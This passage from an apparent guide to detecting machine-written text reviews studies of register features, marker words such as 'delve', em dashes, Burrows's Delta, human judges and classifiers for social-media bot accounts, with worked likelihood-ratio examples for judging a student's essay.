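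The Qwen models were closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus was closest in research introductions and wikiHow instructions. Larger models were not consistently closer. Reinhart and colleagues also found that the larger Llama and GPT-4o models differed from human rates in much the same ways as the smaller ones. A teacher therefore can't assume that a more capable chatbot will be harder to recognise from its register, or that a chatbot that writes convincing stories will write convincing essays.

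The models used nominalisations and present participial clauses more often than people did in every register, except in stories by the Qwen models. Reinhart and colleagues found both habits with different models and a different kind of prompt, so the habits are unlikely to come from the wording of one experiment. All the models also used longer words than people did in all five registers. The machine texts varied less from one another than human texts did, except in conversation, where they varied more.

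### Why base models fit better

In Reinhart's study, the Llama base models used most features, including the participial clauses, nominalisations and passives, at rates close to the human ones. The tuned versions did not. Since the base and tuned versions share the same original training, the difference must arise during tuning. Companies don't publish enough about tuning to show which part of it is responsible. Candidates include the raters' preferences, which Rudnicka and Juzek suspect, and the tasks used in tuning, such as summarising.

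Base models also did well in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), which tested 16 models, some in several settings, on two collections of human texts, one in British English and one in Czech. As in Reinhart's study, each model continued the first 500 words of a text. The researchers scored the continuation on Biber's dimensions, or on eight similar dimensions for Czech, and compared it with the rest of the human text.

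Their score takes account of the fact that people do not stay perfectly consistent either. In the English texts, the second part was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. A model that copied the style of the opening exactly would therefore have missed slightly. The researchers divided each model's average shift on a dimension by a measure of how much the difference between the two human parts varies by chance:

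score on a dimension = average difference between human and machine continuations / standard error of the difference between the two human parts

They then combined a model's scores on all the dimensions into one number, in which smaller means closer to human writing.

In English, the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 did best. Its continuations differed from the human ones by about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did well. Most other models wrote more informational prose than humans did, and spelled out what they were referring to where a human writer would rely on words such as "here" and "then". They reproduced the difference between narrative and non-narrative prose fairly well.

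When the researchers compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that simply continued text and one tuned for chat, the main differences in involvement and narrative were in fiction. News and academic prose barely changed. OpenAI had already done some tuning on the version that continued text, so this comparison probably understates the effect of tuning. The result makes sense if tuning pulls everything towards an informational style, because news is already closer to that style than fiction is. It also means that a register test has less evidence to use on news and academic prose, the kinds of writing that teachers and editors most often have to judge.

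Instructions can shift the register as well. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with a short instruction to continue the text, and again with the long system prompt that OpenAI gave to ChatGPT. In English, the model's style with the long prompt was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short instruction. An analyst who generates comparison texts through the API without ChatGPT's system prompt may therefore get a different register from the one a student gets in the app.

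The Czech results were much worse. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a combined score close to 40, nearly as bad as the worst scores in English. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, since the Czech score combines eight dimensions and the English score six, and the human collections also differ. But several models could not produce usable Czech, and some missed the human style on all eight dimensions, while no model missed on all six in English. Rates measured in English should not be applied to an essay in another language, and the Czech evidence suggests that the mismatch may be easier to see in languages with less training data.

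Given these findings, a register test detects the effects of instruction tuning, not a property all machine text shares. Ordinary chatbot users never use a base model, but training a model to imitate may undo some of those effects, which could weaken the register evidence.

The newest models in these studies came out in 2025, so figures such as GPT-4o's 5.3 may not hold for the chatbots students use in late 2026.

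### From a collection to a single essay

Nieth's 600 texts per model make small differences visible because the quirks of individual writers average out. The quirks in a single essay don't average out, and they may be larger than the difference between people and machines.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays by language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people. Even when asked to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while people who revised essays typically changed each word class by less than 5%.

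Suppose that Marta's essay is a machine version of one she could have written herself, and differs from hers by exactly those averages. Her own version would have had 20 first-person pronouns, 219 nouns and 60 adjectives per 1,000 words, and would have scored about −2.75 instead of −5.05. The human essays average −3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Her version would be above that average and the machine's is below it, but both are within one standard deviation, so both look like ordinary human essays.

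Using many features at once does much better than this. Nieth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on all 67 features to label individual texts of about 400 words as human or machine written. They used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time:

| Register | Texts classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversation | 98.8% | 0.999 |
| BBC news | 95.4% | 0.992 |
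| Introductions to research papers | 95.1% | 0.989 |
| Short stories | 92.3% | 0.970 |
| wikiHow instructions | 92.0% | 0.981 |
| All five together | 88.1% | 0.949 |

As the last row shows, a classifier that ignored register and trained on all five kinds of text at once made more errors than any classifier trained on just one kind.

With an accuracy of 92%, the classifier would wrongly accuse 8% of human writers if its errors fell equally on human and machine texts. On passages of about 500 words, Reinhart and colleagues' classifier mistook 4.2% of the machine texts for human ones and 9.8% of the human texts for machine ones. The likelihood ratio of a "machine" verdict is therefore 95.8 / 9.8, or about 10. If the teacher thinks that one essay in ten in the class is machine written, the initial odds are 1 to 9, and the verdict raises them to about even. That may justify a conversation with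 Marta, but not a penalty.

Even these figures come from favourable conditions. In Nieth's test, the classifier was trained on texts from the same seven models, with the same prompts, as the texts it was tested on. Reinhart and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each model to tell its texts from human ones. These were typically right 93% to 98% of the time, even when the human texts came from the other large collection. They were much less accurate on abstracts of scientific papers, where the machine versions came from GPT-3.5, a model that was not in their training data. There, classifiers trained on the tuned models did better than chance, but those trained on the base models were right only half the time, which is no better than chance. The register and the model both changed in that test, so it can't show which caused the drop in accuracy, but a teacher with an unfamiliar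 kind of assignment and an unknown chatbot faces both changes at once.

Chance also strongly affects the rates in a short text. For such texts, *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers software that can record only whether each feature is present in a stretch of about 100 words. This measure is steadier but loses information. An essay with one nominalisation in every stretch would get the same result as an essay with ten in every stretch, and an excess of nominalisations is among the main signs of instruction tuning.

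## Recognising the habits of a particular model

An excess of nominalisations suggests that an essay went through an instruction-tuned model, but Marta's teacher can't use it to work out which one, because nearly all such models share the habit. Identifying a particular model requires habits that set it apart, and most people look for these in its vocabulary. "Delve" is usually the first word they mention.

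### How researchers found the tell-tale words

One way to find the words a model overuses is to have it write texts and see which words it uses more often than people do. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) describes an early study that compared 9,953 abstracts by GPT-3.5 with 10,000 human ones from PubMed, an index of medical research. GPT-3.5 used 21 terms significantly more often, including "delve", "underscore" and "intricate". Such a list depends on the model and the prompt, though, and nobody knows exactly which models scientists use or what prompts they give them.

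Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided this problem by studying only published abstracts, about 15 million from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed the idea from epidemiologists, who compared the number of deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

For each word, they found p, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it, and q, the share to expect if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued. They left 2023 out of the trend because ChatGPT might already have affected it. They then compared p and q in two ways:

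excess gap = p − q

excess ratio = p / q

The ratio highlights rare words and the gap highlights common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, while "potential" had a gap of 0.052, which means about five extra abstracts in every hundred.

Words go in and out of fashion every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words were in clear excess, and almost all were subject-matter words such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, of which 379 were style words that could appear in a paper on any topic. Two-thirds of those style words were verbs.

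Each gap also gives a minimum for the use of language models. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, a model probably worked on at least 5.2% of abstracts. A group of words gives a higher minimum, because an abstract counts if it contains any of them. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts of 2024.

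Some of the growth in these words can be explained without chatbots. Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, tracked 135 words and phrases that earlier studies had linked to language models. In 2024, 103 of them were unusually frequent, while the frequency of most of 84 ordinary medical phrases had hardly changed. But the rise had begun in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Matsui suggests that models may have learned words that were already coming into fashion, and that tuning on people's ratings then exaggerated their use. Kobak's method allows for a steady rise before 2023, but not for one that would have sped up without chatbots.

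### What later counts show

Two of the same researchers have since returned to the question with a better estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million full papers from PubMed Central, a free archive. They started from the fact that the share of texts containing a word, q, is a mixture of two shares:

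q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_model

Here β is the proportion of texts that a model helped to write, p_human is the share of unaided texts that contain the word, and p_model is the share among the texts with help. Solving for β gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_model − p_human)

Earlier years supply an estimate of p_human. Nobody can observe p_model, but it can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest β that fits the data. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", and the earlier trend predicted 33%. The gap is 17 percentage points, but the formula gives a β of at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. The gap underestimates β because a third of the abstracts that a model worked on would have contained "these" anyway.

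If the group of words is large enough, almost every text that a model has touched contains at least one of them, so p_model is close to 1 and the minimum becomes a fair estimate. On simulated data with a known answer, the method's estimates were never off by more than two percentage points.

Its estimate for 2024 is 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers, well above the earlier minimum of 13.5%. By December 2025 the figures were 68% and 89%. A paper counts if a model helped with any part of it, so the 89% includes papers in which a model only polished a few paragraphs. In passages of equal length, signs of a model were about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%).

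The weak point is p_human, which Holzwarth and colleagues project three years beyond the last data they trust. People may have picked up the models' words in the meantime, or started to avoid them, and either would distort the estimate. The high figures are at least plausible, since over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for help with writing.

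### From a million papers to one text

None of this establishes whether a model helped write a particular text, as Kobak and colleagues say. The equation above shows why. If a model helped with 68% of abstracts in December 2025, and 33% of the unaided ones contained "these", then about 58% of the assisted ones must have contained it to bring the overall share to 50%. The likelihood ratio of the word is 0.58 / 0.33, or about 1.8. A teacher who puts the odds that a model was involved at 1 to 9 would raise them to about 1 to 5 on seeing the word.

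Checking whether a long text contains any word from a long list is no better, because human writers use those words too. Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries using a set of 251 words, and 83% of the papers published in 2022 already contained at least one of them, as did 92% of those from mainly English-speaking countries. Such words were common before chatbots even in short texts. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, found a marker word in a third of engineering abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and in just over half of those from afterwards.

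Some words are much stronger evidence than "these", but they are rare. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) includes yearly figures for abstracts in the journals of MDPI, a large open-access publisher:

| Word | Abstracts containing it, 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Rise since 2021 as a share of the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| facilitate | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 15% |
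| crucial | 3.3% | 9.9% | 7.9% | 58% |
| enhance | 3.1% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 74% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| delve | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 64% |

If models caused the whole rise, the last column is the chance that a model was responsible for the word in a 2025 abstract. For "underscore" it is 97%, which would be strong evidence, but only one abstract in forty contains the word. Most texts that a model worked on therefore have no "underscore", and the teacher could infer almost nothing from its absence in Marta's essay. "Delve" was rarer still, appearing in about three abstracts in a thousand at its peak in 2024.

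### How long a tell-tale word lasts

The table also shows "crucial" and "delve" declining after 2024 while "enhance" and "underscore" kept rising. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), which counted words in abstracts of scientific preprints month by month, found that the best-known marker words had already started to fall in April 2024, soon after researchers publicised them. "Significant", a less conspicuous word that language models also use often, kept rising. The paper's explanation is that authors kept using chatbots but removed the words that might give them away. It argues that a change in the models themselves would have shown up more slowly.

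*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same words over a longer period, using the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, going back to 1982. "Delve" occurred 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026, so it was a sign of AI for only about two years. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. Of 17 words on a published list of markers, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old rate in 2026.

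The list also transferred badly from one field to another. "Steadfast" rarely appears in CHI papers. "Tapestry" was most common in 1995, when researchers were writing about a computer system of that name.

Anyone who measures AI use with marker words now has to choose words that haven't yet faded. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) started from the lists in earlier studies and dropped the words whose use had changed after March 2024. The remaining words will presumably also have to be dropped eventually.

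Function words may remain useful evidence for longer, because hardly anyone notices them. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier to tell CHI papers of 2021 to 2023 from those of 2024 to 2026 by their function words alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.864. The same procedure on papers from 2011 to 2016, split at 2014, reached only 0.581. Recent papers use "across", "while" and "beyond" more, and "of", "a" and "is" less. Authors now tend to write "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface". However, the classifier only distinguishes periods, and part of the change in CHI papers began before ChatGPT was available.

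### Burrows's Delta

Function words were also what separated Hamilton from Madison, and the most popular method for comparing authors by their common words applies to models without any change. The Australian scholar John Burrows introduced it in 2001. It takes the most frequent words in a collection, standardises their rates in the way that Biber's method does, and averages the differences between two texts. For texts A and B and n words,

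Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

where z₁(A) is the standardised rate of the first word in text A. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. Without them, using too many of one word would cancel out using too few of another.

Three words are enough to show the arithmetic. All the rates here are invented, and they are per 1,000 words:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Questioned text | Model X | Model Y |
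|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 30 | 5 | 40 (z = +2.0) | 38 (+1.6) | 28 (−0.4) |
| not | 6 | 2 | 4 (−1.0) | 5 (−0.5) | 9 (+1.5) |
| can | 5 | 2 | 6 (+0.5) | 7 (+1.0) | 4 (−0.5) |

The distance from the questioned text to model X is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.47. The distance to model Y is (2.4 + 2.5 + 1.0) / 3, or 1.97. The questioned text is much closer to model X.

In the Scientific American article, Rudnicka applied the method to hundreds of short texts on diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts was at a distance of 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT collection and 1.49 from the Gemini collection. A tenth of the Gemini texts was at a distance of 0.84 from the Gemini collection and 1.45 from the ChatGPT collection. The two chatbots' texts therefore differed as if they were by two authors with different habits.

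The test was easy in some respects. Each sample was part of the collection it turned out to be close to, so new texts would probably have been somewhat further away. All the texts were on the same subject, and the words compared included "glucose" and "sugar", on which the two chatbots differ sharply. Delta also always gives a nearest candidate, so if Marta wrote the essay herself and the teacher compares it only with ChatGPT and Gemini, one of them will still come out closer.

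Length is the other difficulty. If a writer uses "not" six times per 1,000 words, chance alone would typically shift the rate in a 600-word essay by about 3 per 1,000 either way, which is more than the standard deviation of 2 in the table. Counting 150 different words instead of three averages out much of this noise, but a short essay is still far less informative than many texts from the same source.

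### The same prompts, two years apart

Rudnicka and Juzek tested whether such habits survive from one version of a model to the next. They took an existing collection of essays that six models wrote in 2024 and, in 2026, gave the same prompts to six newer models, matching the original settings as closely as they could. For the main comparison they used only the essays on health misinformation, so that differences in subject would not be mistaken for differences in style. They split these essays into 10,000-word samples and measured the rates of the 150 most frequent words.

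They then ran a principal component analysis. This finds the combination of word rates along which the samples differ most, called the first principal component, then the combination that explains the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 37.6% of the total variation and the second for 11.6%.

The first component mostly separated older models from newer ones, although the procedure had no information about release dates. All six models from the 2024 collection scored between +5.3 and +10.8, and five of the six in the 2026 collection scored between −11.3 and −2.1. The exception, Mistral's Nemo at +4.6, fits the pattern because Mistral released it in mid-2024. The researchers had put it in the 2026 collection as the successor to the Mistral model in the older one. Words typical of the older models included "and", "individuals", "significant" and "promote". The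 newer ones favoured "because", "truth", "real", "not" and "but", and wrote as if arguing with someone.

On this measure, a GPT model from 2026 has more in common with a Claude or Gemini model from 2026 than with its own predecessor. Rudnicka and Juzek think developers may draw on the same suppliers of training text, which would make different companies' models change in similar ways, but they could not check this.

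Within one version, by contrast, the habits changed little. The researchers ran an old Mistral model twice more, with different random choices each time. The two runs scored +8.05 and +7.93 on the first component and −7.07 and −7.12 on the second. The essays from the original 2024 run scored +8.27 and −5.41, close on the first component but not on the second. A different version of the software that runs the model might explain the gap.

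Models of the same generation can still differ widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 25 times as many contractions as GPT-5.4 Mini. The earlier Claude Haiku had used only 2,550 per million words, less than a tenth of Haiku 4.5's rate, so a teacher who had learned in 2024 that Claude rarely writes "don't" would have been wrong about the newer model.

The models differed in which kinds of contraction they used as well as in how many. Gemini 3 Flash used forms such as "don't" about nine times as often as forms such as "it's", whereas most of the models used forms such as "it's" more often. A simple search would have missed many contractions, because the models used eight different characters for the apostrophe.

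Rudnicka and Juzek believe that a model's underlying idiolect can't be prompted away, but their experiment gave every model the same neutral instruction, so it did not test this. It does show that a fixed list of "signs of AI" describes a few models over a year or two, usually in one kind of writing. Such a list is useful only if it records which models it came from, when and in what register, and the analyst compares these with the questioned text. Nakajima and Mizuno similarly found that their detectors often failed on a new model version with an unfamiliar vocabulary.

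### Wikipedia's list and the em dash

The best-known list of signs of AI writing is a guide by Wikipedia volunteers who clean up machine-written articles. It covers vocabulary, formatting and broken markup, but also content, such as the tendency to replace specific facts with general praise. The inventor of the first train-coupling device, for example, becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". This habit could well outlast the use of any particular word, since it comes from models' tendency to produce statistically likely text.

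The editors present the list as a set of observations, not rules, and point out that much of its contents also turns up in human editorials, blogs and fan fiction. They add that each model and version has its own idiolect, so a habit of GPT-4 may not be one of Gemini's. In the version that FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quoted, they also warned that some signs, especially punctuation and formatting, may not apply outside Wikipedia.

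These warnings are easily lost when people share the list. Editors compiled it from many thousands of machine-written passages, so they have a good idea of what machines do, but a likelihood ratio also needs the rate at which people do the same thing in the same register. The signs work well enough for the volunteers' main purpose, finding bad articles, because removing empty praise improves a page whoever wrote it. A teacher who accuses a student of using a machine has to be right about who wrote the text.

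The em dash, the long dash that sets off an aside, is the sign people cite most confidently. McGill University attributes its popularity with language models to the text they learned from, much of it copied from the web, and to the way developers assessed that text. Its history on the web is odd. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), researchers collected almost half a million English-language pages from the past five years. These are some of the rates per 10,000 words:

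| Collected in | Em dashes | "AI vocabulary" such as "delve" and "interplay" |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| July 2023 | 4.2 | 21.4 |
| July 2024 | 4.6 | 23.6 |
| July 2025 | 8.6 | 28.2 |
| January 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 |

Use of the vocabulary rose at once and then levelled off. Em dashes did not increase in ChatGPT's first year and a half, so someone compiling a list in 2023 would have had little reason to include them. Their use then more than doubled between mid-2024 and the start of 2026.

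Kosch and colleagues found a similar delay at CHI. They counted every typographical form of the dash, because old scans often turned one into another. The rate was between 0.7 and 1.4 per 1,000 words in each year up to 2025, then rose to 2.1 in 2026.

Em dashes have become more common on the web, but they are still poor evidence that a machine wrote a particular text. If people's own use has stayed at its January 2023 level, about half of the em dashes on the web in January 2026 would have been there without language models. Some people use them constantly in their own writing.

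Companies have also responded to the complaints. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their saved instructions. The absence of em dashes is therefore even weaker evidence of human authorship than before. OpenAI's newer models also seem to use "delve" less, as Yakura and colleagues suggested when the word declined in podcasts.

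### How well readers can judge

Some people say they can recognise machine writing without a list, and a small group does appear to have this ability. In a 2025 study, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles in English, decide whether a person or a model had written each one, and explain why. The machine articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and OpenAI's o1, and the researchers had paraphrased some or tried to make some sound more human.

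Five readers who often used chatbots for writing, but had no training in detection, voted on whether AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority was wrong about only one, which beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be nearly 2%. The readers relied heavily on typical AI words, but they also noticed when an article was too formal or had nothing original in it. As models change, readers will need to learn new typical words.

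Ordinary readers do far worse. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 native speakers of Czech, mostly young and well educated. GPT-4o had continued the openings of Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs. In each of 17 rounds, participants saw about 100 words each of GPT-4o's continuation and the real one, side by side, and had to pick the human text. One group learned after every round whether they had been right, while the other got their results only at the end.

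The group without feedback was right 55.4% of the time and the group with feedback 65.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking out the machine text from a pair is close to what the AUC measures, so these results correspond roughly to AUCs of 0.55 and 0.65, well below those of the classifiers that use Biber's features. However, the classifiers had texts of about 400 words, in English. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% each round.

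More worryingly, readers without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and at the highest level of confidence they were right less than half the time. Many seem to have wrongly expected machine prose to be stiff and hard to read. They therefore tended to take the more readable text for the human one, which misled them whenever GPT-4o had written it. Among readers given feedback, confidence became a much better guide to accuracy.

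The two studies appear to conflict on whether experience helps. Among the Czech participants, those who used AI more often were no better at spotting it, probably because the question covered any use of AI, not writing in particular, and because 100 words contain little evidence for an experienced reader to use. Russell and colleagues' best readers also voted as a group and saw whole articles.

Teaching experience is not a reliable substitute for knowing a model's habits. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study in which new teachers could hardly tell essays by learners of English from essays by a model. Experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, perhaps because it did not occur to them that a model can write badly on request.

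A teacher who feels certain about Marta's essay may therefore have no better than even odds of being right, unless someone has checked that teacher's earlier judgements. A colleague can do this by mixing supervised essays from the same course with machine essays on the same questions, removing the names, and counting how many of the human essays the teacher calls machine-written.

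## Judging short casual posts and chat

Marta's teacher has a 600-word essay to judge, but Dan has only 34 words about a boiler, and a forum moderator who suspects that a program wrote a reply may have even fewer. The two shorter texts are also casual, so results from essays, abstracts and news reports are of little use in judging them.

### What shapes casual writing online

Herring (2012), in *Grammar and Electronic Communication*, reviewed research on email, chat and text messages and found that "internet language" varies systematically with the language used, the situation, the user and the technology.

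In live chat, people answer each other within seconds, so they drop articles and subject pronouns ("saw it, will call landlord") and split a thought over several messages. Researchers who counted pronouns, negations and similar words found that online writing usually falls between speech and traditional writing, with live chat closer to casual speech and email closer to formal prose. Recorded conversation, the register in which Nieth's models did worst, is therefore only a rough guide to how people text.

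Length limits affect how people write. Text messages once had to fit into 160 characters, and Herring reports that respellings such as "2day" and "gr8" were especially common in them. Twitter, now called X, doubled its limit to 280 characters in November 2017, and users immediately wrote fewer abbreviations and more words such as "the". Platforms also have their own conventions, such as hashtags on Twitter.

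The most visible choices are in spelling and punctuation, such as "u", "wanna", "helloooo" and "!!!". Herring reports that native speakers make very few of these respellings by accident, though they look careless. Repeated letters and exclamation marks take extra typing and convey feeling that a voice would otherwise carry. A fairly small set of such spellings has become conventional, and people rarely invent new ones outside playful communities.

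Writers choose casual spellings consciously, so anyone can list them and ask a model to use them. An imitator can easily overdo the conspicuous signs, because they are less common than people think. *Enregistering internet language* reports that the supposed features of internet language are relatively rare in real instant messages, and Herring found the same for emoticons. A message full of "lol" is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote it, and the lack of "lol" in Marta's messages is only weak evidence that a machine wrote them.

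### Measuring a text of seventeen words

Biber's method is unreliable on texts this short. Suppose, as in the invented figures for Marta's essay, that contractions average 14 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 18. A 17-word post with one contraction has a rate of 59 per 1,000, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the writer types "do not" instead of "don't", the rate falls to zero, which is 0.8 standard deviations below the average.

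Clarke and Grieve (2019), in *Stylistic variation on the Donald Trump Twitter account*, studied 21,739 tweets posted from 2009 to early 2018. The tweets averaged 17 words, and the researchers recorded only whether each of 63 features was present in each tweet. They then used multiple correspondence analysis, a counterpart of factor analysis for yes-or-no data, to find features that tend to occur together. Clarke and Grieve (2017) had earlier applied the same approach to racist and sexist tweets.

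The strongest dimension reflected little more than tweet length (correlation 0.87), because a longer tweet has room for more features. The next dimension ran from conversational tweets, with "you", contractions and question marks, to announcements with many nouns and links. It is close to Biber's contrast between involved and informational language, and its correlation with length was below 0.15. Anyone using this method on a suspicious post should therefore first remove the effect of length, or compare the post only with others of similar length.

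Clarke and Grieve also found that Trump's tweets became more informal when he spoke to his political base and more formal when he addressed the wider electorate. An account that suddenly turns formal may therefore have a new audience or a new writer, since several people may share an account. Other researchers had tried to separate Trump's own tweets from his staff's by the type of phone that sent them, but Clarke and Grieve considered this unreliable because staff may have used the same type.

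### Nine models replying on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Clarke and Grieve's method describes human style, and they did not test it on machine text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models could match casual replies. They had nine open models reply to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum as particular users might have. For each model and platform, they trained a classifier to tell the model's replies from an equal number of human messages.

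In the standard set-up, the model received a short description of the user. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Models without instruction tuning were hardest to detect, as in the studies of longer texts. The one large model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, was no harder to detect than the small ones. Replies on X were harder to detect than those on Bluesky or Reddit.

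The researchers then gave the models samples of the user's earlier replies and related posts, which made detection harder for nearly every model. Training on users' writing had mixed effects and sometimes made detection easier. Finally, each model wrote 20 candidate replies to each post, and software picked the most human-looking one. Even after these steps, the classifier was right 70% to 80% of the time.

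Hashtags and emoji were among the best clues on X at first but mattered much less after optimisation, as one would expect of features that people choose consciously. Average word length became the most useful clue on all three platforms. Human and machine texts also still differed in emotional tone and in toxicity, a program's score for how hostile or insulting a text is. Toxicity was among the best clues for nearly all nine models, including those without instruction tuning, so tuning a model to be polite cannot be the whole explanation.

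Looking human also had a cost in meaning. The researchers measured how close each machine reply was to what the user had really written. Software turned both replies into lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their meaning, and compared them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if the replies are unrelated. To see how far selection could raise the score, the researchers also picked from the 20 candidates the one closest in meaning to the real reply. These are the median similarities:

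| | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Candidate closest in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Most human-looking candidate | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Choosing the candidate reply that sounded most like a person on the platform and choosing the one closest to what the user actually wrote led to the same candidate only 5% to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. A model could do either, but it rarely managed both in one reply. This does not help a moderator much with a single post, because the moderator has no real reply to compare it with, but it is more useful to someone who knows the supposed writer's opinions well.

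The detection figures probably overstate the classifier's ability. As in Nieth's test, it trained on replies from the same model it was judging. The models also had to reply in one sentence while people could write as much as they liked, so length may have helped the classifier identify some replies. On Bluesky and Reddit, word count was among the more useful clues in the standard set-up.

Even taken at face value, 75% accuracy is weak evidence about a single reply. If the error rate is the same for people and machines, a "machine" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 75/25, or 3.

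### Imitations of real users in 17 languages

A detector can also learn from imitations made for the purpose. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 263,594 pairs, each with a real message from Reddit or Telegram and a machine imitation of it. The real messages came from 6,326 users in 17 languages. To produce the imitations, they gave two open models, one small and one large, a discussion and a description of the user, and had them write what that user might have posted at the same point. For some imitations they also supplied the user's contributions to similar discussions.

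The researchers then tried five existing detectors and trained several of their own on part of the collection. They tested all of them on messages from users who were not in the training part, and on Fox8-23, a set of tweets from real accounts that people had run with language models. These are the AUCs for single messages:

| Detector | Imitations | Real bot accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing detectors | 0.60–0.70 | 0.54–0.62 |
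| Classifier trained on counts of linguistic features | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Three small language models trained as classifiers | 0.96–0.97 | 0.71–0.72 |

Existing detectors did little better than guessing on single posts. Training on imitations greatly improved detection of other imitations of the same kind, but most of that gain disappeared on the bot accounts, which came from a different platform and different models. Nakajima and Mizuno saw a similar drop when they tested their detectors on an unfamiliar model version. The bots in Fox8-23 should also have been fairly easy to detect, because they had revealed themselves in their own posts and used models that wrote less well than current ones. Better-hidden bots would probably lower the scores further.

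Longer messages were again easier to judge. The best detector's AUC was 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150, while the existing detectors scored only 0.58 to 0.63 on the shortest ones. Imitations were harder to detect if they came from the larger model or if the model had seen the user's similar discussions. The best detector judged the human message more machine-like than the machine one in 4.7% of pairs when the model had seen those discussions, and in 1.4% when it hadn't. All the detectors trained on the collection did worst in Chinese, where the best of them reached an AUC of only 0.73.

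### Judging an account instead of a message

A moderator usually wants to know whether a program runs an account, and an account may have posted hundreds of messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore averaged each detector's scores over all of a user's messages:

| Detector | Imitations, per user | Real bot accounts, per user |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing detectors | 0.63–0.80 | 0.67–0.86 |
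| Classifier trained on counts of linguistic features | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Small language models trained as classifiers | 0.99 | 0.94–0.99 |

On the real bot accounts, the best detector scored 0.72 when judging one message and 0.99 when judging an account. Twenty messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

Averaging helps because much of the variation between messages is chance. One post has a link, the next is three words long, and their scores vary accordingly. Suppose human and bot scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and bots score 0.8 higher on average. A random bot message then outscores a random human one 71% of the time (an AUC of 0.71), which is close to the result for single tweets. Averaging n independent messages divides the standard deviation by √n but leaves the gap at 0.8. The AUC rises to 0.87 with four messages per account and would reach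 0.99 with twenty.

The measured figure for twenty messages was lower, about 0.97. One likely reason is that an account's messages aren't independent, since each writer has habits that raise or lower every score:

variance of an account's average = variance between writers + (variance between one writer's messages / n)

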